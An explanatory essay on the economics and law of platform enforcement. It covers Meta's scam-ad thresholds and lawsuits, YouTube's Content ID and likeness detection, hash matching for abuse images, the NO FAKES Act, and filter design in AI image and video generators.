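That $100 is Meta's net cost after subtracting what it earns from the fraudster. If the fraudster's ads earn Meta a profit of $500, the resulting complaints, fines and lost trust must cost it $600. If they cost less than $500, Meta profits from the fraudster and has no financial reason to ban them, even if it is certain they are committing fraud.

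This calculation leaves out the victims' losses. If the fraudster takes $5,000 from users, adding their loss raises *h* to $5,100 and lowers the threshold to 27 per cent. Wrongful bans also hurt people outside Meta. If each one costs an innocent business $5,000, the threshold rises to about 58 per cent, which is still far below 95 per cent.

There can be better reasons for a high ban threshold than protecting revenue. If the scores overstate the probability of fraud, so that only 70 of every 100 advertisers scored at 95 per cent are fraudulent, Meta needs a high threshold to avoid banning many innocent businesses. A ban also achieves less when the scammer can return the same day with a new account. And a company with a milder measure doesn't need to ban at moderate probabilities, just as a card issuer can phone the customer instead of declining the payment. But the phone call helps the issuer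 establish whether the payment is genuine, whereas charging an advertiser more doesn't help Meta find out who the advertiser is.

The setting mattered because much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's systems had already flagged. But some scams didn't break Meta's rules, so even a perfect detector of rule-breaking would miss them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, its staff found that only 23 per cent broke the company's policies. The rest, they wrote, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These scams included fake concert tickets and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent large technology firms.

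### How much fraud Meta could afford to stop

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a document from that February. The manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and said the limit covered revenue from scam ads as well as from harmless ads blocked by mistake. Meta's team therefore had to count blocked scam ads as lost revenue, whereas a bank's fraud team can count blocked fraud as a saving.

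Meta estimated that scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, earned it $3.5 billion every six months. Blocking about 4 per cent of those ads would have used up the 0.15 per cent allowance unless other advertisers bought the freed space. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give this some support, because it planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. That would have been very hard within the limit unless legitimate advertisers replaced most of the lost revenue.

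Meta also treated advertisers differently according to their size. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" accumulated more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Some of the gap arises innocently, because large advertisers run more ads and so attract more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate ads, a firm that ran 50,000 of them would collect 500 undeserved strikes. Meta could correct for that by judging advertisers by the proportion of their ads that were flagged, not the number. Blocking large accounts would also have lost Meta the most revenue. Four fraudulent campaigns that it removed in 2025 had together been bringing in $67 million a month.

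The company's earlier priorities also followed its commercial interests. In 2022 it rated scam ads a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fakes of celebrities and major brands, which could upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce engagement and revenue. People who lost money to unknown firms' investment schemes had no such influence. Even the favoured groups lost some protection when Meta then laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It also told safety staff to limit their use of its computers while it spent heavily on virtual reality and AI. Stone said Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

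Users could report fraud, but their reports had little effect. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of these. The company hoped to reduce that to 75 per cent.

This makes Meta's best-known sign of progress harder to interpret. Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Platformer questioned how much a fall in reports showed when Meta dismissed so many valid ones. People may stop reporting scams if their reports are dismissed. The 96 per cent figure concerned messages, not ads, so it doesn't disprove Stone's claim. Regularly checking a random sample of ads would provide better evidence than either figure.

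### Enforcement on Chinese advertisers

China bans its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to foreigners. Those ads earned Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19 per cent of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta sold most of the ads through 11 large Chinese agencies, which also let smaller agencies use their accounts. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of these protected accounts, the ad stayed up until an employee could review it. This rule was meant to prevent false positives, but the review could take days or never happen, and staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Fraudsters could get the same protection by renting access to an account. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested this by telling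 three agencies that he wanted to run banned ads. Each sold him access for $30 or less plus a commission. More than 20,000 users saw his ads, which asked whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week.

In the second half of 2024, a special anti-fraud team at Meta cut banned ads from 19 to 9 per cent of the company's Chinese revenue. On annual revenue of $18 billion, that drop is worth about $1.8 billion. Staff then recorded that Meta had asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16 per cent of Chinese revenue.

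Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months and had again stopped approving new agencies in late 2024. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. It reported on a February 2025 document in which managers gave up trying to bring Chinese ads into line with those from elsewhere and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm steady. Stone described this as a decision to focus on the most serious risks to users everywhere.

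The figures moved sharply in both directions within about a year, which makes it hard to believe that Meta lacked the technical means to do better. They do not prove that the team caused all of the improvement, since there was no comparable group of advertisers that it left alone. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, most of it through protected partners. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the spending. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, a former head of business integrity at Meta, suggested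 measuring how often each agency's ads break the rules and dropping the worst agencies.

### What regulators changed

In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate enforcement on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, and staff noted in one document that six months' revenue from the legally riskiest of these ads would almost certainly exceed any settlement. According to the same document, the leadership had decided to act only when new regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

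Many regulators wanted Meta to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff thought this would reduce scams and that the company could introduce it in any country within six weeks. They estimated that it would cost roughly $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 revenue, from advertisers who would fail or avoid the check. Google had been verifying its advertisers since 2020 and reported in 2025 that it had covered more than 90 per cent of them. Meta considered an announcement of its own for 2025, then cancelled it. Stone said that verification was not a "silver bullet" and that 70 per cent of Meta's revenue already came from verified advertisers.

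Taiwan made it cheaper for Meta to verify advertisers than to run unverified scam ads. Its regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each such ad, and Meta's staff calculated that the total would exceed the company's profit there. Meta hurried to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry later reported that scam ads for investments had fallen by 96 per cent and those impersonating people by 94 per cent. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, scam ads immediately fell by at most 29 per cent. The ministry's figures cover a longer period and particular kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system, so verification alone probably doesn't explain the larger falls.

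Some of the harm moved abroad. Advertisers usually choose several countries at once, so when Meta's system could not show an unverified advertiser's ad in Taiwan, it showed the ad more often in the other countries. Staff wrote that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move there too. Meta therefore recovered much of its lost income. When Horwitz placed his test ads, the system required verification for Taiwan and Singapore but accepted the ads without it for the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

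Japanese officials instead judged how well Meta was tackling scams by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its ads. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Eventually they found none for four days in a row. They described the aim as making bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared, and the company adopted the method in other countries.

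Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from Facebook and Instagram, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. Each deletion protected some users, but once staff choose what to delete by copying an inspector's searches, the inspector can no longer use those searches to judge how much fraud remains elsewhere.

Meta's analysts also estimated that it could cost the company up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. That is close to their estimate of the cost of verifying every advertiser in the world, and about ten times the expected fines.

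### The lawsuits so far

Victims in the United States must first get past Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most civil liability for what their users post. Investors briefly did so in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had impersonated a Bank of America executive to sell shares in a small Chinese company, and investors say they lost more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. The investors argued that Meta's Advantage+ tools had used AI to write and illustrate some of the ads. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that Section 230 did not protect material that Meta had generated. The same tools had offered Horwitz ten new versions of his test ad, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady weekly income.

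Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that software rather than a person had reviewed the ads. He said Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a company "knows" what its software has detected. If every fraud score counts as knowledge, a platform might have a legal incentive to produce fewer scores.

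The investors' success lasted less than three months. A federal law bars most group lawsuits under state law over false statements that led people to buy shares. The investors had argued that Meta helped to write the ads, which made their case one about Meta's own false statements, and Seeborg dismissed it on 11 June. Another judge applied the same reasoning to two similar cases in July. As Goldman explains, the argument that defeated one of Meta's defences gave it another. This second defence should not apply to a victim of a fake health product, who has bought no shares.

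Courts dismissed two other suits under Section 230 itself. Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, brought by financial advisers whom scammers had impersonated, because they accused Meta of amplifying the ads, not of writing them. They refiled but conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats, which Meta called "fatal", according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that the judge found Meta's latest arguments "very compelling". A federal judge in Baltimore dismissed the other suit, over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

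Some Facebook users have tried contract law instead. Meta's terms of service mention taking "appropriate action" against harmful content. In September 2025 a judge allowed users to sue over that promise, but not over Meta's alleged failure to warn them, according to MLex's *Meta must face Facebook users' US claims over scammers, judge rules* (2025). Meta has appealed. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's argument that it never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. In the earlier case *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg interpreted the terms as Meta does.

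Governments have also sued, relying partly on the Reuters documents. Rhode Island filed its case on 22 October 2026. According to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state alleges that Meta charged suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them, helped to create some of the ads with its AI tools and opposed advertiser verification. It wants penalties, refunds for consumers, a court-appointed monitor and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. Having to return the profits would change the calculation behind the 95 per cent threshold, because a fraudster's payments would no longer offset the costs of letting the fraudster stay.

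| US case | Who sued | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Bouck* | Investors | Meta won in June 2026, under securities law |
| *Daigneau* and *Irving* | Investors | Meta won in July 2026, on the same ground |
| *Suddeth* | Impersonated financial advisers | Meta won in March 2026; the judge heard a revised claim in August |
| Baltimore property ads | Private claimants | Meta won in June 2026, under Section 230 |
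| *Calise* | Defrauded Facebook users | Contract claims survived in 2025; appeal pending |
| *Forrest* | A mining magnate whose likeness scammers used | Survived Section 230 in 2024; no verdict |
| Consumer-protection suits | US Virgin Islands, Consumer Federation of America, Santa Clara County, Rhode Island | Filed between December 2025 and October 2026; undecided |

European law also protects platforms that merely host other people's material, but on 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled that Meta could not rely on this protection because its ad auction and feed algorithms gave it control over what people saw. Thomas Kehl, co-founder of the German financial education brand Finanzfluss, had sued with his company over investment scams that used his face and the company's name. Reuters' *German court rules Meta liable for fake ads on Instagram, Facebook* (2026) says they reported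 nearly 260 violations in August 2024 alone, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of them.

Meta must stop showing fake Finanzfluss ads or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also pay damages and disclose how many people viewed the ads and what it earned from them. The court rejected some broader demands and limited the ban to the examples in the case and close variations (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). The order therefore gives Meta a much stronger reason to protect one well-known face and brand than to stop scams that impersonate nobody. Meta disagrees with the judgment and can still appeal.

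On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected this, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission decides. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission*, puts the maximum fine at 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. On Meta's 2025 revenue, that would be about $12 billion, or 12 times the most the company had expected to pay in penalties.

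## YouTube's copyright matching system and its extension to faces

YouTube uses Content ID to find copyrighted music and film in uploaded videos. The system dates from 2007 and produced 2.5 billion copyright claims in 2025. A match usually brings in income, because the copyright owner can leave the video up and collect money from the adverts YouTube sells with it. Meta, by contrast, usually loses income when it blocks a scam ad. In 2025 YouTube began offering its paid creators a similar search for AI-made copies of their faces, though nobody yet earns a share of the advertising income from those matches.

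### How a match becomes a claim

A rightsholder such as a record label gives YouTube a reference file, like a song recording, and states in which countries it owns the rights and what YouTube should do with matching videos. YouTube then computes a *fingerprint* of the file, a compact numerical summary of how it sounds or looks. An audio fingerprint might record which pitches are loudest at each moment. That pattern stays recognisable when somebody compresses the song, cuts it to 20 seconds or talks over it, even though the computer file is then completely different.

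YouTube fingerprints every new upload and compares it with the whole database. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of an audit of Content ID, describes a two-stage search for music. The software first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, which can catch a cover version. It needs both stages because a label often owns the recording while a publisher owns the composition, and both can claim the same upload.

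Rightsholders choose what happens to a video they claim. They can block it, earn money from adverts on it or only track how many people watch it, and their choice can differ between countries, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*. A wedding video with a pop song in the background might earn money for a label in Germany and be unavailable in Japan. Rightsholders chose to earn money from more than 90 per cent of claims in 2025.

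A matching fingerprint shows that two recordings are alike, but not who owns them, whether the copyright has expired or whether a reviewer may lawfully quote them. YouTube relies on the claimant's entry for ownership and doesn't ask for an expiry date, so a claim can continue after a work enters the public domain unless the claimant updates the entry or an uploader objects.

### Why YouTube built it and who can use it

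In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over its users' uploads, and music labels threatened to do the same. YouTube had a defence under an American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A platform doesn't owe damages for what its users post if it acts against repeat offenders and removes infringing material when the owner sends a notice. The platform does not have to search for copies itself.

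Content ID went further than that because YouTube needed the big rightsholders as partners as well as a defence against them. A removed video earns nothing, but one that a label claims and leaves up can earn money for both the label and YouTube. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026), Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business development with record companies, similarly says Content ID turned one of the industry's biggest worries into a new source of income. YouTube's payments to rightsholders through the system had passed $9 billion by December 2022, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, and $12 billion by December 2024, an increase of roughly $1.5 billion a year. European law has since added a stronger legal reason by requiring YouTube to make its best efforts to license works and prevent re-uploads.

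YouTube offers three main copyright tools. Normally, only large rightsholders get direct access to Content ID, its matching system. The figures for the tools' use in 2025 come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Tool | Who qualifies | Rightsholders using it in 2025 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Any copyright owner | 295,531 | Asks YouTube to remove a video the owner has found |
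| Copyright Match Tool | Paid creators and owners with a short record of removal requests | 173,338 | Finds copies, which the owner can ask YouTube to remove |
| Content ID | Approved owners with large catalogues and trained staff | 4,454 | Blocks, earns from or tracks matches automatically |

Those 4,454 companies accounted for 99.48 per cent of all copyright actions on YouTube, averaging about 560,000 claims each. In 2024, Content ID's users made only 0.31 per cent of their claims by hand, and the rest were automatic, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

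A musician without direct access to the matching system can often use it through a distributor or a rights-management firm, usually for a fee or a share of the income. That may not be worth it for someone whose songs earn little on YouTube.

YouTube restricts access to its matching system because a single false reference file could divert other people's income, or block lawful videos, every time the software found a match. The company's figures support this caution. In 2025, its reviewers judged more than 6 per cent of removal requests sent through the open web form to be probable false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate of attempted abuse in the other tools.

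In a recent case of such abuse, Media Nov Records, a year-old company that uploads AI-generated loop videos to YouTube in bulk, claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube took down her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. The claim was apparently a removal request rather than a Content ID claim, so the case supports YouTube's argument for limiting who can use Content ID, the more powerful tool. It also shows that an appeal may achieve little when nobody examines it properly.

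### What a low dispute rate can show

An uploader who thinks a Content ID claim is wrong can dispute it, but the claimant decides the dispute first. The claim lapses if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days. If the claimant rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or send a formal removal request. A valid request takes the video down and puts a strike on the channel. If the uploader still objects, YouTube restores the video and the claimant has to go to court.

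| Stage, for claims made in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | about 8.7 million (67%) |
| Claims that reached the point where the claimant had to sue | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 |

Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75 per cent of the time. YouTube treats the small share of claims that are disputed as a sign that Content ID makes few mistakes, and the uploaders' success as evidence that the process works.

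But the number of successful disputes depends on two things, how many claims are wrong and how many of the people affected object. Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong and *q* the share of those that uploaders successfully dispute. About 0.35 per cent of all claims ended in a successful dispute, so if each of these claims was wrong,

*e* × *q* = 0.35%

If every uploader with a good case disputed the claim and won, 0.35 per cent of claims would be wrong, but if only one in ten did, 3.5 per cent would be, or about 87 million claims a year. It is impossible to tell from the dispute rate alone which is right. Some disputes also succeed against valid claims, because a claimant who doesn't reply loses automatically. In a study of 29 disputed claims cited by Arnórsson and colleagues, 21 ended because the claimant didn't reply.

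Many uploaders have little reason to object when a label runs adverts on, say, a holiday video they never planned to earn money from. Those who dispute a claim take a risk, because the claimant can respond with a removal request, and YouTube warns in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that repeated or malicious abuse of the process can lead to penalties. The digital-rights group EFF argues that creators feel pressure not to dispute claims because they fear losing their channels. The claimant risks much less, though YouTube can withdraw its access to Content ID and holds the advertising income from a disputed video until the dispute ends.

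Arnórsson and colleagues tested the system more directly by uploading music whose copyright status they knew. The matching was generally accurate, but Content ID flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because ownership records were incomplete or unverified. It flagged about 90 per cent of the works represented by major labels and roughly 50 per cent of those from other labels. Some of that gap may exist because small labels chose not to take part, but their music still has less protection.

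The audit's result could hold even if few claims overall are wrong. In an invented sample of 1,000 videos with music, 950 use songs somebody owns and 50 use songs free for anyone to use. If Content ID flags 90 per cent of the first group and half of the second, it makes 855 correct claims and 25 wrong ones. Under 3 per cent of the claims are then wrong, but a person who uploads free music has an even chance of receiving a wrong claim. At that error rate, the official figures would mean that uploaders successfully dispute about one wrong claim in eight. A system can therefore have a low dispute rate and still treat a particular group badly.

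Dispute figures also leave out what the system misses. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that unauthorised uploads, many of them films from major studios, drew more than 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people had watched a copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* around the time of its release in cinemas. YouTube's spokesman replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, a figure that does not show how many it missed.

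YouTube can still reasonably argue that many uploaders could be worse off without Content ID. If rightsholders had only the web form, they would probably decide on a whim whether a video with a few seconds of a hit song stayed up. With Content ID, the uploader usually keeps the audience and the label gets the money. The system works best for uploaders who would accept that exchange, and worst for those who depend on the income and own their music or have a right to use it.

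### Matching images that earn nobody money

The same technique can find images of sexual abuse, although no rightsholder is seeking advertising revenue from those matches. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images. The software converts a picture to black and white, resizes it and divides it into a grid. It then measures how the brightness changes within each square and turns the results into a string of numbers called a *hash*. This hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, whereas an ordinary file checksum changes completely if one pixel changes.

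Microsoft funded the image-matching technology and gave it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse images. Facebook adopted it in 2011, and other large platforms followed. In 2015 Microsoft added a free online version for companies that couldn't easily run their own. The low price helped the technology spread. Analysts have also already confirmed that the images on the matching lists show abuse, so a close match is rarely a mistake and a company can remove the image without upsetting legitimate customers. Possessing the images is a serious crime, and no mainstream advertiser wants to appear near them.

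American law requires platforms to report child abuse images they know about, but it generally does not require them to look for such images. Reporting is very uneven. In 2023 Meta's services sent the National Center more than 30 million reports, while Apple sent 267. The comparison is rough because Meta runs public social networks and Apple mostly stores private files, but Apple had also dropped a plan to scan photos being uploaded to its online storage after privacy advocates objected. PhotoDNA recognises only images already on a list, so it misses newly made abuse images and most new AI-generated ones. Platforms also can't run it on their own servers to check end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

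StopNCII does a similar job for adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. The British charity SWGfL launched it in 2021 with support from Meta. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash, so the image never leaves the device. StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, which check it against what users post. For photos, the hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated photos differ in about 128 positions on average, and a common setting counts two photos as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer.

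A victim who has no copy of the image can't use StopNCII, and a site that profits from such images has little reason to join. US law now provides some incentive. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any copies they know about. Hash matching is a cheap way for companies to deal with those copies.

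### From songs to faces

Hashes and copyright fingerprints both need an original to compare with. A new deepfake has no original, because the person never said or did what it shows. YouTube's *likeness detection* therefore looks for the person's face.

YouTube announced the project in December 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars and athletes, and the first wave of paid creators got access on 21 October 2025. According to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026), YouTube opened a pilot for selected officials, political candidates and journalists on 10 March 2026, admitted talent agencies, management companies and the entertainers they represent on 21 April, and extended the tool to all creators aged 18 and over from May. The feature remains experimental and is not available in every country. YouTube uses "creator" so broadly that almost any adult user can count as one,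 according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026).

To enrol, a person gives Google a photo of a government identity document and a short selfie video, then waits up to five days for approval. YouTube creates a mathematical template of the face from the selfie video and from images of the person in their own uploads. It scans each new upload once, but not videos posted earlier, and lists possible matches for the person to review. The software has to detect every face in an upload, including children's, to find the enrolled ones, but YouTube says it immediately discards the data on everyone else. It keeps an enrolled person's template for up to three years after they last signed in, or until they turn the feature off.

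The early access for celebrities and paid creators fits YouTube's commercial interests. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* pointed out in 2025 that no federal law gave people a general right over their likeness comparable to copyright. YouTube therefore had less legal reason to act than it had in 2007, but its business depends on stars and successful creators, who could lose sponsors or fans to convincing fakes. Famous people are also frequent targets and useful testers, so the rollout order doesn't prove that money determined it. YouTube also extended the tool within about seven months to people who bring it very little income.

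### How YouTube handles a match

The enrolled person can ask YouTube to remove a video on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if it reuses their own footage, or leave it up. After a privacy request, the uploader has 48 hours to respond, according to Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You*. YouTube's staff then decide, taking into account whether the video is parody or satire. Copyright owners using Content ID can block a video automatically, but a person who finds a fake of their own face needs a reviewer to approve its removal.

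YouTube moved the two systems closer together in August 2026. A *likeness claim* can now block a video completely, and it appears beside copyright claims in the uploader's account. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, the video wasn't altered or made with AI, or the person doesn't appear in it. Labelling the video as AI-made is not a defence. A likeness claim carries no strike, so the uploader risks less than in a copyright dispute. YouTube hasn't said how long reviews take or how many disputes succeed.

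YouTube also hasn't given a figure for removals. When it opened the pilot to politicians and journalists, it said only that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year. Amjad Hanif, who runs its products for creators, said most of the matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. One reason may be that the software also finds genuine clips of the person, which don't qualify for removal on privacy grounds. Fan edits can also bring a popular creator new viewers. Hanif was describing people who make a living from attention, and a private person whose face appears in a fake confession or advert would probably see much less benefit.

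YouTube has considered letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness, as rights holders can with music. That would give both YouTube and the person depicted a reason to keep such videos up. It might suit performers who already sell the use of their image. For everyone else the useful option is removal, which produces no income to pay for finding the videos.

YouTube began matching voices after faces. In September 2026 it added voice as an extra signal to make its matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December it began introducing a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of singers' voices. Artists and their representatives can request removal or leave the song up, but they can't yet collect money from it (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). The tool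 is for musicians, so someone whose cloned speaking voice plays over unrelated pictures may still have to find the video and report it themselves.

### Who remains outside

Nobody under 18 can enrol in YouTube's face-matching tool. A parent can file a privacy complaint for a child, but someone has to find the video first, which is what the tool was built to do. Adults also have to find videos themselves if they don't want to give Google their identity document and a face scan, an understandable reluctance given that other people created the risk. Adults who do enrol are still unprotected on other sites, because YouTube searches only its own uploads. Sharing face templates between companies, as StopNCII does with image hashes, would be riskier, because a hash identifies one particular image while a face template could help any company that received it recognise the person anywhere.

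### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law, would give platforms a stronger reason to act for people outside these groups by creating a national right over a person's voice and visual likeness. According to S&P Global (2026), it would make people and companies liable for distributing unauthorised AI replicas, and platforms liable for hosting replicas they know the person did not consent to. A platform that promptly removes what people report would be protected from liability, much as it is under the copyright law, and would not have to search for fakes itself. The bill would therefore suit a company that already has a removal process, and YouTube has supported versions of it since April 2025.

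According to *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026), a guide by AIR Media-Tech, which sells services to YouTube creators, a platform that ignores valid reports could owe up to $750,000 for a single video under the current bill, or $25,000 if it had made a good-faith effort to comply. Suppose that wrongly removing a lawful video costs YouTube $100, and that leaving up an unlawful one would cost it $25,000. By the threshold rule, YouTube should remove any reported video with more than a 0.4 per cent chance of being unlawful. EFF warned in June 2026 that platforms would react this way and remove parody without checking it carefully. The bill exempts parody, news reporting and criticism. It also lets uploaders contest a removal, and the video can return if the complainant doesn't sue within 14 days. How well this would protect uploaders depends on how many are willing to object, and judging by the Content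 ID figures, few might be.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, asked the full Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which any one senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, citing the risk to satire and other free speech, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). His objection kept the bill from passing, but he offered to work with Blackburn on the text.

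## Copyright and intimate-image filters in image and video generators

YouTube's matching systems search for copies and fakes already uploaded. The developer of an image or video generator can act earlier by stopping the software from making them. In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator that drew studios' characters without permission. OpenAI announced a new rule three days later, when the studios objected. That winter Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised pictures of real people, including children, on Musk's social network X. The company took 11 days to put the feature behind a paywall and 16 to restrict edits that undress people, and Grok still made such pictures afterwards.

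### Where a filter can act

A developer can put filters in four places. It can remove pictures from the training data. Classifiers can check the user's written request, or *prompt*, and any photo the user uploads for the model to alter. The developer can also inspect the finished picture before the user sees it.

Removing training data affects everything the model later generates. A model trained without nudity draws it badly, but it can combine things it learned separately, so clean data alone can't guarantee safe images. Checking the prompt saves the computing power that generating an image for a refused request would have used. But a model sometimes draws a famous character that the prompt didn't name, which only a check on the output will catch.

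Controls on uploaded photos matter most for preventing intimate images of private people. A studio can give a developer a list of its characters, but no comparable list of private people exists, and a photo doesn't show whether the person in it consented to the edit. The developer can avoid both problems by blocking all requests to undress someone in an uploaded photo. This rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as a clothing shop's edits to photos of its own swimwear models.

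Developers usually combine several checks. The safety document OpenAI published with Sora 2 lists classifiers for prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and users' comments, as well as filtered training data. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three checks misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly stops 2 per cent of legitimate ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of harmful requests get past all three, but together the checks stop almost 6 per cent of legitimate ones. In practice, checks tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so adding more helps less than this example suggests.

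### Sora's rules for characters and people

Sora 2 came with an app that showed a TikTok-like feed of short AI videos. At its launch on 30 September 2025, users could include copyrighted characters unless the owner had opted out. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) describes a user who put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Owners had to name specific characters in a form or flag individual videos, and could not protect their whole catalogue with one request. OpenAI told talent agencies and studios about the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, but an independent illustrator would have had to learn about it another way.

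The animation site Cartoon Brew reported that agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, said that preventing infringement remained OpenAI's responsibility. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that copyright owners would instead have to opt in, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits*. Studios had recently sued other makers of image and video generators, so OpenAI had good reason to expect a lawsuit. Altman promised the change "soon", so OpenAI may have taken longer than three days to have a working filter.

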